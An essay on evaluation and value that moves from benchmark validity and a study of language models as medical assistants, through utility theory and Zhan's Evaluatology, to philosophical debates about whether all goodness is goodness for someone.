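# Value as an effect on stakeholders, and whose preferences decide when an AI system is good

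## Evaluation, preferences and utility functions

The philosopher Michael Scriven defines evaluation as the process of determining the merit, worth or value of things, though in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation* he writes "significance" instead of the more familiar "value". Professionals evaluate products, employees, research proposals, public programmes and AI systems. A company evaluates a model before letting it answer customers, and a hospital evaluates the software that will sort its emergency patients. The computer scientist Jianfeng Zhan objects that people read words like "merit" and "worth" differently, and he defines the value of an object as its derived effect on a stakeholder, meaning an effect that reaches an interested person or organisation through an earlier effect. Testing that definition requires some older ideas about evaluation and preference.

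The word "good" doesn't refer to a fixed list of properties. Scriven notes that a good apple lacks worms and bruises, but nobody learns this from the definition of an apple, and what makes a clinic good changes as medicine changes. So an evaluator usually begins by breaking "a good X" down into criteria for that kind of X, and then looks for something measurable that is relevant to each criterion.

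Scriven argues that a public programme should be judged by its effects, "measured in terms of what they mean to those you affected", with its costs and the alternatives also taken into account. Shoppers similarly judge a car by what its drivers need, not by what the manufacturer intended. Scriven criticises the habit of judging programmes by whether they met their managers' goals, because those goals may have been too low or irrelevant to the people the programme served, and a programme can meet all of them while doing damage that nobody listed.

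### What a benchmark score measures

Most published claims about how good an AI system is rest on benchmarks. Following earlier work, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is a fact about a set of answers, and the claim that the model can reason is an inference from it. That inference is only as good as the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon.

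The evidence from benchmarks is often weak. Bean and 28 other expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity (that they measure what they claim to measure), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will have been chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score predicts little about harder arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, begins with the complaint that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves.

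Even when a measure of ability is valid, the ability may do nothing for the people who are supposed to benefit. Andrew Bean also led a randomised study of this, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with Payne and colleagues. In it, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had the help of a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people without them, and the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

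Many of the problems arose in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and across the study users often failed to pick up correct suggestions. Exam questions do not test for these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, while the participants' success rates were below 20%. The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and newer models have replaced all three that it tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether real users would benefit.

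*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) points out that a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score, usually treats the cost of running a model as zero, although whoever deploys the model has to pay it. One user may reasonably prefer the larger model with 95% accuracy and another the smaller one with 90%. A ranking also doesn't show whether anything on it is good enough. As Scriven observes, the top item on a list may have negligible merit and the bottom item may be superb. An evaluator has to grade the items against an outside standard to find out.

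### Three triage systems

In this invented example, a hospital compares three software systems for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, with its current practice. The numbers in the table are also invented, and they show only the difference each system makes relative to current practice.

| System | Minutes of waiting saved per patient | Urgent cases caught that would have been missed, per 10,000 patients | Staff minutes saved per patient |
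|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 2 |

No system in the table does worse than current practice on these three quantities. If one system matched or beat the others in every column, the hospital could simply choose that one, but none does. A saves the most time for both patients and staff but catches no additional urgent cases. B catches the most additional urgent cases but saves the least time. C is between them in every column.

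Adding up each row doesn't settle which option is best, because the sum mixes minutes with patients and depends on the unit the hospital uses for the middle column. With the current entries, the totals are 16 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, so A wins. If the hospital instead counts urgent cases per 100,000 patients, the middle entries for A, B and C become 0, 30 and 10, the totals become 16, 35 and 22, and B wins, even though nothing has changed in the emergency department. Counting columns doesn't settle it either. A beats each rival in two of the three columns, but that makes A the best only if a missed emergency counts for no more than a slow queue.

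Over 10,000 patients, choosing A rather than B saves about 1,333 hours of waiting and 500 hours of staff time, but misses three urgent cases that B would have caught. Someone has to decide whether that is a good trade, and they cannot do so just by measuring the same three quantities more precisely.

Scriven calls this kind of table a profile, and he likes profiles because they show strengths and weaknesses without forcing everything onto one scale. They fail when the buyer needs a single winner, because the evaluator must then weight each dimension, and he warns that such weights are extremely difficult to validate. Evaluators usually look for the weights in the preferences of the people concerned.

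### Preferences

A preference is a particular person's comparative evaluation, which ranks one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another, and from the judgment that something is good, which need not involve a comparison. A person can prefer X to Y, prefer Y to X, or be indifferent between them.

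Most of the theory also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

Both assumptions can be disputed. A hospital director may be unable to say how many hours of waiting would balance one missed emergency. Perhaps she has not thought about it enough, in which case reflection will give her an answer, or perhaps the two goods have no common measure and no answer exists. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, since an indifferent director would be happy to toss a coin.

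Philosophers argue against transitivity with a row of coffee cups, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. The money pump is an argument for transitivity. A collector who prefers stamp X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a few cents for each swap and end up with the stamp she started with and less money. This argument works only if she would always pay something for another swap, however many she has already made. Many economists still treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, while allowing that real people may violate it.

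### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the numbers represent one person's preferences. In the simplest case they represent only the order:

u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y.

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of someone's preferences, so the size of the gaps between its numbers means nothing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

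That is not enough for the hospital, which needs to know whether going from one missed case to none matters more or less than shortening a long wait. Cardinal utility captures the size of such differences. Economists long doubted that anyone could infer it from people's choices, since choosing tea over coffee shows which a person prefers but not by how much.

The way round this, which Frank Ramsey found in 1926 and John von Neumann rediscovered, is to look at choices between gambles. It relies on expected utility: take the utility of each possible result of a gamble, multiply it by the probability of that result, and add up the products. Suppose the tea drinker ranks gambles by their expected utility. Set milk at 0 and tea at 1. A gamble that yields tea with probability p, and otherwise milk, then has expected utility

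p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and this gamble, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, coffee has utility 0.8 for her. Another drinker who ranks the drinks in the same order might be indifferent at p = 0.2. They have the same ordinal utilities, but the first thinks coffee is nearly as good as tea and the second thinks it is little better than milk. The method can also give utilities outside the range 0 to 1. If the first drinker is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of hot chocolate or milk, then 1 = ½ × u(hot chocolate), so hot chocolate has utility 2.

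The 0 for milk and the 1 for tea were arbitrary. Start instead with milk at 10 and tea at 60, and the same choices put coffee at 50 and hot chocolate at 110. Each new number is 50 times the old one plus 10. In general, take any utility function u and form u′ = au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number at all. For a gamble with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which sum to 1,

EU′ = Σ pᵢ(auᵢ + b) = a Σ pᵢuᵢ + b = a × EU + b.

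Since a is positive, whichever gamble has the higher expected utility under u also has it under u′. The two functions fit the same choices, so we can't tell from any choice which function is right. Changing b moves the zero, and changing a changes the unit. Temperature scales differ in the same way. 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, the utility of hot chocolate is twice that of tea under one function, where the values are 2 and 1, but not under the other, where they are 110 and 60. Ratios between differences stay the same, so the step from milk to coffee is 0.8 of the step from milk to tea under both functions.

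Other changes to the numbers would misrepresent her preferences. Squaring the original utilities keeps the order of the drinks but turns coffee's 0.8 into 0.64, which ranks a 70% chance of tea above certain coffee, the reverse of what she would choose. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is "unique up to positive affine transformation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it. This means that only the function's zero and unit can be chosen freely. One person's numbers therefore don't determine how they compare with another person's.

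The axioms include completeness, transitivity and continuity, and continuity bears directly on triage. A patient might want a shorter wait but refuse it if it carried any risk, however small, of a missed emergency. No gamble between a shorter wait and a missed emergency would then be exactly as good to her as her current wait, so the method could not give her a utility function. Few people act this way, since most will cross a busy road to save a minute, but some say they would refuse any such risk in a hospital.

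The axioms describe how a rational person would choose, but real people depart from them. The textbook section *Prospect Theory* sets out a rival account, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. In one example, twins with identical tastes are indifferent between a $10,000 raise and an extra day of holiday each month, so they toss a coin and take one each. The theory predicts that neither will later swap, even for a $500 bonus. If the theory is right, patients might answer a question about waiting times differently once they are used to a short queue.

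For a patient walking into the invented hospital, A and B are two gambles. Under B she waits eight minutes longer than under A, but there is a 3 in 10,000 chance that staff catch an emergency they would have missed under A. If she ranks gambles by expected utility and cares about nothing else in the table, B is better for her when 0.0003 times the utility to her of the catch exceeds the utility to her of avoiding the extra wait. The table gives the probability and the extra wait but neither utility, and the utilities may be different for another patient.

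A nurse looking at the same table may care most about the last column, where A saves her three more minutes per patient than B. *Prospect Theory* includes a similar case, a diagnostic program that a company sells to a doctor. The program's advice could reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient, and these values may differ greatly.

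## Value defined as a derived effect on a stakeholder

If a diagnostic program can reflect the values of the company, the doctor or the patient, calling it good is incomplete unless we say for whom. Zhan includes the stakeholder in his definition of value. His theory, Evaluatology, treats evaluation as the discovery of effects.

Zhan, of the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed the theory from his research on benchmarks. In the preface to *Evaluatology* (2025), by Zhan, Wang and colleagues, he recalls wondering why medicine tests drugs in randomised trials while computer science scores processors with benchmark suites, which could give very different numbers for the same chip. An earlier technical report, also called *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), described evaluation as applying well-defined conditions to something and inferring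 its impact. It already included a value function representing "stakeholders' concerns or interests". Later that year, in *Fundamental concepts and methodologies in evaluatology*, Zhan (2024) admitted he had "struggled to fully depict" the field. In 2025, after reading *The Book of Why* by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, he redefined it as the science of uncovering effects.

*Evaluatology: The Science of Uncovering the Effects*, by Zhan and colleagues, is published by the press of BenchCouncil, a benchmarking organisation to which Zhan belongs. The publisher's catalogue dates the book to 20 November 2025 and includes no reviews. In the preface, Zhan reports only encouraging reactions to the theory.

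### From a cause to a value

*The Science of Evaluation*, the part of the book that contains the theory, starts with two objects, A and B. If measurable or testable differences occur in B depending on whether A is present, then A is the cause, B is the affected object, and the difference in B is A's effect. In an evaluation, A is the evaluated object. (What should take A's place when A is absent is a difficult question in itself.)

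A processor runs nothing without memory, a disk and an operating system, so an evaluator has to time a whole computer. Zhan uses the term "direct affected object" for the smallest system on which someone can directly measure or test an effect. A processor is a component of its direct affected object, the computer, whereas a drug acts on its direct affected object, the patient, from outside.

An effect on one object can also lead to effects on others. In one of Zhan's examples, fans of a superstar use computers with different processors to snatch up concert tickets. The processor affects how the computer runs the ticket program, and the computer's performance in turn affects the fans. The fans are an indirect affected object, and the effect on them is a derived effect. Zhan notes that a chain of effects may pass through several indirect affected objects.

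Other things influence the result at every link. For instance, the choice of compiler affects how fast a program runs on a given processor. Zhan calls such things essential external objects. The evaluator observes an overall effect, to which both the processor and the external objects have contributed. To separate their contributions, the evaluator draws a boundary around the evaluated object, the affected object and every external object that matters. Zhan calls everything inside this boundary a self-contained evaluation system. To study a derived effect, the evaluator draws another boundary around the later link in the chain.

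In *Applications*, the last part of the book, Zhan and his colleague Fanda Fan write the calculation as a subtraction. If Y is the measured outcome and E its average, then

true effect = E[Y | object present, external objects fixed] − E[Y | object absent, external objects fixed].

They also split the measured outcome into the object's own effect, the effect of the external objects, an interaction between the two, and noise. The subtraction removes the effect of the external objects, and averaging reduces the noise. The interaction remains because it too occurs only when the object is present. Suppose triage software saves ten minutes per patient in a fully staffed department and four in a short-staffed one. Both figures are true effects, but neither is very informative unless the evaluator also reports the staffing.

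In the last step, Zhan defines the evaluated object's value as its derived effect on a stakeholder. A stakeholder is an intelligent life, or a system made up of intelligent life, "that holds a stake of responsibility or interest" in the object. Unlike other affected objects, stakeholders can choose freely among candidates, so to find the value of one processor, the evaluator must also work out what rival processors would do for the same stakeholder.

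An effect has no value without a stakeholder. Zhan calls it meaningless to discuss the value of the gravity that pulled down Newton's apple. The question would make sense if the Earth also affected the apple's sweetness, which growers and eaters care about, particularly for someone thinking of planting apple trees on the moon. His AI example also describes an effect but not its value. The evaluated object is an image-classification algorithm, and the direct affected object consists of labelled images, the algorithm's implementation and a computer. The effect is on accuracy, which leaves nobody better or worse off until someone uses the classifications. Most benchmark scores also measure only this kind of effect.

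### The processor and the drug

Zhan's main example is a business that earns more when its applications run faster. Processor A is faster than processor B but uses more power, so it brings in more revenue at a higher cost. His diagram shows two stakeholders, one with a high income and one with a low income.

He gives no figures, but invented ones show how far the two values can diverge. Suppose A completes 1,000 more jobs a day than B and uses 10 more kilowatt-hours of electricity, at $0.20 each. One firm earns a cent per job and another earns a tenth of a cent. The daily gain from choosing A over B is then

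- for the first firm, 1,000 × $0.01 − 10 × $0.20 = $8;
- for the second firm, 1,000 × $0.001 − 10 × $0.20 = −$1.

The processors differ in speed and power by the same amounts for both firms. Yet A is the better buy for one firm and the worse buy for the other, and an accountant could check both results. Zhan's definition works best in cases like this, where "Which processor is better?" has a definite answer once someone names a firm, but not before.

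In the drug example, which is harder, the evaluated object is the drug and the direct affected object is a patient or a group of patients. The external objects include pressure at work and the quality of air and water at home. Zhan writes that the stakeholders "could be patients' families, hospitals, or the government".

That list omits the patient, though few people have a stronger interest in a drug than the person who takes it. This may be an oversight, but adding her would be awkward because the definition requires value to come through an earlier effect, and the drug acts on her directly. Taken literally, the definition counts her cure as an effect, but her family's relief and the hospital's freed bed as value.

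One solution is to treat the patient's body as the direct affected object and the patient as the stakeholder. A drug lowers her blood pressure, and the lower blood pressure gives her more years of life. *The Science of Evaluation* supports this reading in a later chapter, where the affected object in drug evaluation is "the human body". The definition then gives the result most people would expect, but only because the evaluator divided the chain of effects to produce that result.

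*Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation* (2024), which builds on Zhan's framework, makes a related criticism that the general framework doesn't distinguish between evaluated objects such as a drug and a CPU. That criticism is about measurement, since users notice the performance of a whole computer, which makes it hard to attribute a difference to the processor. For a definition of value, the more important difference is what the object acts on. A computer has no interests, so an evaluator can treat it as a link in the chain without leaving anything out, but the patient's interests can be left out when the chain runs through her to the hospital.

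### The five axioms

Zhan puts five axioms under the theory. In plain words:

1. The result of an evaluation either reveals an effect or derived effect that has a physical meaning, such as a running time, or depends entirely on a value function.
2. If the evaluator knows the whole self-contained system, the effect has a true value that she can try to find. The same holds for a derived effect if she knows the system around the later link. Otherwise the effect is undefined.
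3. If the same object has different effects on two occasions, differences in the surrounding conditions account for it.
4. The effects of two objects are comparable if the external objects are equivalent.
5. Estimates from samples of the external conditions converge on the true quantities.

Axioms 2 to 5 mostly express good experimental practice. Zhan acknowledges that the convergence in the fifth axiom depends on how well the sample represents the population. If a hospital tests triage software only on weekday mornings, more tests will make its estimate more precise for those mornings, but the estimate may still be wrong for Saturday nights.

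The second axiom is the most demanding, since the evaluator must identify every external object that matters and be able to measure its influence. Zhan concedes that in practice people will usually have to make do with an imperfect system, which yields only an approximation. Derived effects on people add a complication because, in his view, free will governs the world of intelligent lives alongside cause and effect. The effect of a faster processor on a firm therefore depends partly on whether its managers use the time saved to take on more orders or to send the staff home early. Zhan holds that the method for derived effects still works for stakeholders, "albeit with a slight difference", in that the evaluator must include their alternatives. He doesn't explain how to treat a derived effect that depends on what the stakeholder freely decides to do next.

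The first axiom introduces the value function, a rule that combines several measured quantities into one composite metric, which doesn't need a physical meaning. In the processor example, the buying organisation collects data on performance and energy efficiency, then explicitly or implicitly formulates a function that maps the data to one or more composite metrics. Zhan equates the processor's merit or worth with the value this function assigns.

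### Whether value so defined is objective

Zhan says the varying interpretations of "merit" and "worth" are one of the two main reasons earlier writers failed to make evaluation a discipline. Scriven also believes that evaluators can determine merit objectively, but Zhan complains that without an objective interpretation of the word "it's easy to fall into the quagmire of subjectivity." He criticizes Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln more strongly for holding that individuals construct the results of an evaluation and groups negotiate them. He replies that they ignore the fact that the effect of any object is objective, and he believes derived effects are objective too.

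Value varies between people on Zhan's definition too, so such variation can't be what is wrong with the older words. Processor A, for example, has a different value for each firm. A fact can be relative to someone without being a matter of opinion, just as chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people. The firms' gains and losses are facts of this kind. The more serious worry is that value depends on what people happen to want, and Zhan's account contains two ideas about this that can lead to different conclusions.

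His definition treats value as a derived effect on the stakeholder, which has to be discovered, but his account of the value function treats it as the output of a rule that the stakeholder chooses. Suppose the manager of the second firm cares only about the number of completed jobs and writes a value function that ignores electricity. That function ranks A above B, even though the firm loses a dollar a day by buying A. The manager has made a mistake if value is the effect on the firm's profit, but she can't be mistaken if value is whatever her function yields. The first axiom doesn't rule out her function, because it lets the value function alone determine the composite metric.

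Zhan could answer that a good value function should track the derived effect, and he does write that a composite metric "could be interpreted" within the system around the stakeholder. For a firm that cares only about profit this works well. The right function is

jobs × revenue per job − kilowatt-hours × price of electricity,

and both weights are facts about the firm and its market. Nobody has to choose them. They are available, however, only because every effect on the firm eventually arrives as money.

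An AI system affects most people in more than one way. A triage system may give a patient a shorter wait, a slightly higher risk of a missed emergency and less time with a nurse. A sufficiently careful study could measure each of these derived effects, but combining them into a single value requires weights, which would most naturally come from the patient's preferences. Those preferences are also facts, in the sense that she can report them and others can test them against her choices. So one could still call the resulting value objective, although it would depend on her attitudes, which is much of what people mean when they call value subjective.

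Zhan's apple example supports this. Asking about the Earth's value makes sense there because growers and eaters care about sweetness. His objectivity claim is therefore convincing for each derived effect on its own, and for a combination of effects when they all reduce to one quantity the stakeholder wants. In other cases, someone still has to choose the function that combines them.

Choices enter before any results are in, too. For Zhan, part of designing a benchmark is to settle the stakeholder's requirements, including how much error to tolerate and how much to spend. He writes the problem as

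minimise cost, subject to discrepancy < ε,

where the discrepancy is the gap between the result of the practical test and that of a perfect one. The higher the stakes, the smaller ε should be. The true effect of a triage system doesn't depend on ε, but the figure that people end up with does. A vendor who pays for the test and a patient who bears the risk may want very different values of ε.

### Stakeholders who cannot choose

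Zhan defines a stakeholder differently in different parts of the book. In the opening chapter, a stakeholder is any intelligent life or organisation of intelligent lives. This makes everyone a stakeholder in everything, although an object that does nothing for a person would have no value for her. The definition in *The Science of Evaluation* adds that a stakeholder must have a responsibility or interest.

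The addition matters in two kinds of case. A burglar loses out when a household installs a better alarm. He is an intelligent life, so he is a stakeholder under the opening chapter's definition. Under the later one, that depends on whether his wish to get in counts as a relevant "interest", and Zhan gives examples of stakeholders but no test for this. Including responsibility also makes stakeholders of people whom the object may hardly affect, such as an official who has to approve an AI system but will never use it. She would be a stakeholder even though the system has almost no value for her.

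Both definitions allow animals to be stakeholders, since Zhan counts them among the intelligent lives. They exclude "automatic objects", which Zhan and colleagues describe as able to investigate the world but lacking free will. Rival accounts of standing set different boundaries.

The role of free choice is more problematic. Zhan uses the term "value" for the derived effect on a stakeholder, "as a stakeholder could make free choices among different EO candidates", where EO stands for evaluated object. A bank can choose between two AI models for screening loan applications, but the applicants can't, and often they won't know which one the bank is using.

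On a strict reading, the applicants aren't stakeholders. An evaluator could still record what happens to them, because Zhan's idea of evaluation covers all effects and derived effects, but only effects on the bank and others with a say would count as value. A model that raised profits by turning away reliable borrowers from poor districts could then have a high value without qualification, however it affected those borrowers. This would be an odd result for a definition meant to make people ask for whom a thing is good.

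A more generous reading fits the text better. Zhan and colleagues define free will as the capacity to make free and intentional choices, which intelligent lives in general have to different degrees. An applicant has that capacity even if the bank gives her no opportunity to use it here. Zhan's examples also support this reading, since he lists families as stakeholders in a drug although they rarely choose the patient's medicine. On this reading, the applicant is a stakeholder because she has an interest in the model, and being refused a loan is part of the model's value for her.

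But then the applicant's interest, rather than the choice among candidates, explains why effects on stakeholders should be called value. A newborn baby is an even clearer case, because it can't choose between two incubators, yet one may still be much better for it. Zhan could keep the link with choice by asking what a person would choose if someone offered her the alternatives and explained them. He doesn't propose this, and it would help more with the applicant than with the baby.

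### Several stakeholders, one decision

If the applicants count as stakeholders, the bank has at least two values to consider, and one may be positive while the other is negative. Zhan insists that a client is only one stakeholder among several and that serving the client can't justify leaving out the others. He also maintains that the views of different stakeholders, such as consumers and managers, "do not contradict". This is correct as a point of logic, since "the new model is better for the bank" and "the new model is worse for the applicants" can both be true, and the same methods can establish both.

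But the bank will install only one model. To get from those two statements to a choice, someone has to decide how much the applicants' losses matter compared with the bank's gains, or give one side a veto, or hold a vote. Zhan's *The Science of Evaluation* gives no rule for this. Its value function combines different effects on the same stakeholder, but not effects on different stakeholders. That gap doesn't matter in the processor example, because each firm can buy its own processor.

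It does matter when Zhan and Fan apply the theory to research institutes. They reasonably object that existing evaluations rely on publication and citation counts, and propose looking at an institute's effects on its country, on industry and on humanity. Their indicators include alignment with national strategy, the rate at which technology reaches the market, and the Human Development Index. Evaluators then compare the results with target levels. One institute could meet its national and industrial targets but miss the one for humanity, while another did the reverse. Zhan and Fan don't explain how to rank the two, or who should set the targets.

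Zhan sometimes reaches an overall verdict. He writes, in his opening examples of effects, that a criminal act "invariably yields a detrimental effect". But under his definitions, a theft has a separate value for each stakeholder, and its value for the thief may well be positive. He can call the effect detrimental without saying for whom only if he counts the victim's loss as greater than the thief's gain or doesn't count the thief's gain at all.

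## Whether value is always value for someone, and what it consists in

Most people would say that a theft is bad, and not only bad for its victim. Philosophers disagree about whether calling something bad means more than that it is bad for someone. Under Zhan's definition, value is always value for someone, because an effect has no value until it reaches a stakeholder. The definition doesn't specify what makes an effect good for that stakeholder. Suppose a chatbot app keeps lonely people company. One user, Omar, enjoys it and wants more of it, and he has stopped seeing his friends. An evaluator could confirm all of this and still not know whether the app has been good for him.

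### Several meanings of "good"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives four main examples of how people use the word "good": "Pleasure is good", "It is good that you came", "It is good for him to talk to her" and "That is a good knife". A sentence that says something is good for a person is usually about that person's welfare. "It is good that you came" doesn't mention anyone who benefits. Philosophers call this kind of value good simpliciter, or plain good.

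The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, distinguishes a good knife from a useful or beneficial one. A good knife serves the purpose of knives well, but even a poor knife is useful when it is the only one in the kitchen. Something is beneficial if it promotes the good, or welfare, of some being. The less good of two effective medicines still benefits the patient, whereas the better of two knives may still be a bad carving knife. Similarly, a language model can be good at answering medical questions without benefiting the people who consult it. In Bean's randomised study, people with a model's help chose no better than people without it.

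Usefulness depends on an end that someone happens to have, whatever that end is worth. Von Wright points out that the failure of a man's plan can be good for him, even though whatever ruined the plan was harmful to it. He treats judgments of usefulness, such as whether smoking will slow a runner down, as purely causal. A judgment of benefit also has a part he calls axiological, which relates the effects to the good of a being, and that relation isn't causal. Zhan's methods deal with the causal part. They could establish that triage software shortens a patient's wait by ten minutes, but it is a separate claim that her life goes better as a result, even if nobody would dispute it.

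Money is good because of what it buys, so its value is instrumental. Things worth having for their own sake have final value. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Christine Korsgaard warns against confusing the distinction between instrumental and final value with the one between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from elsewhere. Shelly Kagan's example of final value that is not intrinsic is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone may treasure the pen for its own sake, but because of its history rather than anything in the pen. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists Korsgaard and Kagan among the philosophers who hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

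A thing's value can depend on its relation to a person without the thing being merely a means. AI systems are nearly always means, but a chain of derived effects should eventually reach something worth having for its own sake. In Zhan's processor example, the chain stops at a firm's revenue, which is another means. Von Wright leaves open whether a family or a state has a good of its own or only the good of its members, and the same question applies to a firm.

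### An argument that value needs a beneficiary

Richard Kraut and Korsgaard both claim that nothing can be good without being good for someone. One can argue for their view in four steps:

1. Whatever is good is good as a means or good as an end.
2. A means owes its goodness to the end it serves.
3. Whatever is good as an end is good for some being.
4. So all goodness depends on something's being good for some being.

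An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) supports the first two steps. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it brings them pleasure. The explanations have to end with something good in its own right.

But this doesn't show that they stop at a benefit to someone. Suppose John's health is good for John and nothing further explains why. If John is a villain, one may consistently hold that his health is good for him and that it would be better if he were ill, without meaning better for anyone. G. E. Moore would stop the chain at this plain goodness, and Kraut at what is good for John. They disagree about the third step, which needs its own argument.

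One such argument is grammatical. Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil*, holds that "good" always needs a noun, spoken or understood, as in "a good knife". If someone calls a beautiful landscape good, we should ask "a good what?" The usual answer is "a good state of affairs", but Geach and Philippa Foot object that states of affairs are too thin a kind to set a standard for what counts as a good one. Foot suggests that when people seem to call something simply good, they mean that it is good for someone they haven't mentioned.

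Even if Geach is right about the grammar, Foot's suggestion doesn't follow. Judith Jarvis Thomson agrees that all goodness is goodness in some way, but she treats being good for someone as only one of those ways. For example, a proof can be a good proof even if it never benefits anyone.

Moore, by contrast, took "good for Jack" to mean something plainly good that Jack possesses, which would make plain goodness the more basic idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this analysis unpromising, and it fits badly with the villain, whose health is good for him even if it isn't good that he has it. Piller (2014) asks what room is left for plain goodness once we consider what is good for people, and contrasts this with Plato's view that things become beneficial by reference to the good.

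Defenders of the beneficiary view also have to explain why benefits to people matter. If they reply that people are valuable, they have to say for whom. Theunissen proposes that the value of human beings lies in their capacity to be beneficial for themselves. This keeps the theory consistent, but it is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks that a person would matter even if she had lost that capacity.

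Wiggins (2009) develops a weaker thesis from von Wright, that the central case of something good is a being faring well. Other kinds of goodness would then relate to that case in various ways, and some might have no beneficiary. Abma observes in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* that much of this debate consists of arguments about the concepts themselves. The cases below raise more doubt about the third step.

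### A beautiful world, the last man and the unborn

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it if we could. If he is right, its existence is good as an end without being good for anyone.

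A reader who tries this pictures both worlds, so she may be reacting to what they would be like to see. She has also learned to care for beautiful places in a world where someone might always come across them. These replies explain why Moore's judgment is tempting, but they don't show that it is false. Moore himself didn't rely much on this judgment. In the same book he gave unseen beauty almost no value compared with the appreciation of beauty, and by the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he thought that anything good in itself must include some consciousness.

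In Richard Routley's 1973 example, the last man on Earth spends his remaining time destroying every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if possible. No human being will suffer from this, but Routley thinks the man does wrong. A defender of the beneficiary view can agree. Von Wright holds that whatever literally has a life, plants included, has a good of its own, so the last man harms the animals and plants he destroys. On this reading, the case counts against limiting beneficiaries to humans (who has standing is a separate dispute) but not against the third step.

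Suppose instead that the last man dynamites a lifeless canyon. Fewer people will object, and those who do may be condemning his contempt rather than judging the world worse without the canyon. *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (Green, 1996) applies Korsgaard's distinctions to the common environmentalist claim that there are intrinsic values in nature. Those distinctions allow a canyon to have final but extrinsic value, like Lincoln's pen. But the canyon would get that value from its history, which isn't a beneficiary, so anyone who accepts that the canyon has such value gives up the third step.

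Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder to explain away because it involves people. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and the child has a bad start in life, though a life well worth living. If she had waited some years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, with a better start. Suppose the first child's lifetime welfare is 40, the second's would be 70, and the girl fares equally well either way. Waiting seems better, but it wouldn't have been better for the first child, who would never have existed. If she doesn't wait, the second child never exists, so her decision isn't worse for that child either.

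Zhan's subtraction of one situation from another doesn't work here, because each child exists in only one of the two. Even an ordinary product like a dating app raises this problem. It changes which children are born, and nobody can work out what it did for those children by comparing their lives with and without it.

Some philosophers accept that the outcome is no worse if the girl has a child now. Others say that she wrongs the child anyway, perhaps by violating a right, but it is odd to call someone a victim who is glad to be alive and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit's principle is that, if the same number of people will live in either outcome, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This seems the best reply. It still ties the value of an outcome to how well people's lives go, but drops the claim that a better outcome must be better for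 some particular person.

Zhan's definition is therefore easier to defend for a triage system than for a policy that changes who is born. The same patients exist whichever software the hospital buys, and anything good about the software will be good for some of them or for someone else.

### What makes an effect good for someone

According to hedonism, an effect is good for Omar to the extent that it adds pleasure to his life or removes pain. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended versions of this view. A hedonist would add up Omar's enjoyment of the app over his whole life, subtract any later loneliness, and compare the result with how his life would have gone without the app.

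Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard objection to the view that only pleasure matters to a person's welfare. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. If the view were true, she should plug in for life as long as the experiences were pleasant enough, but most people say they wouldn't plug in.

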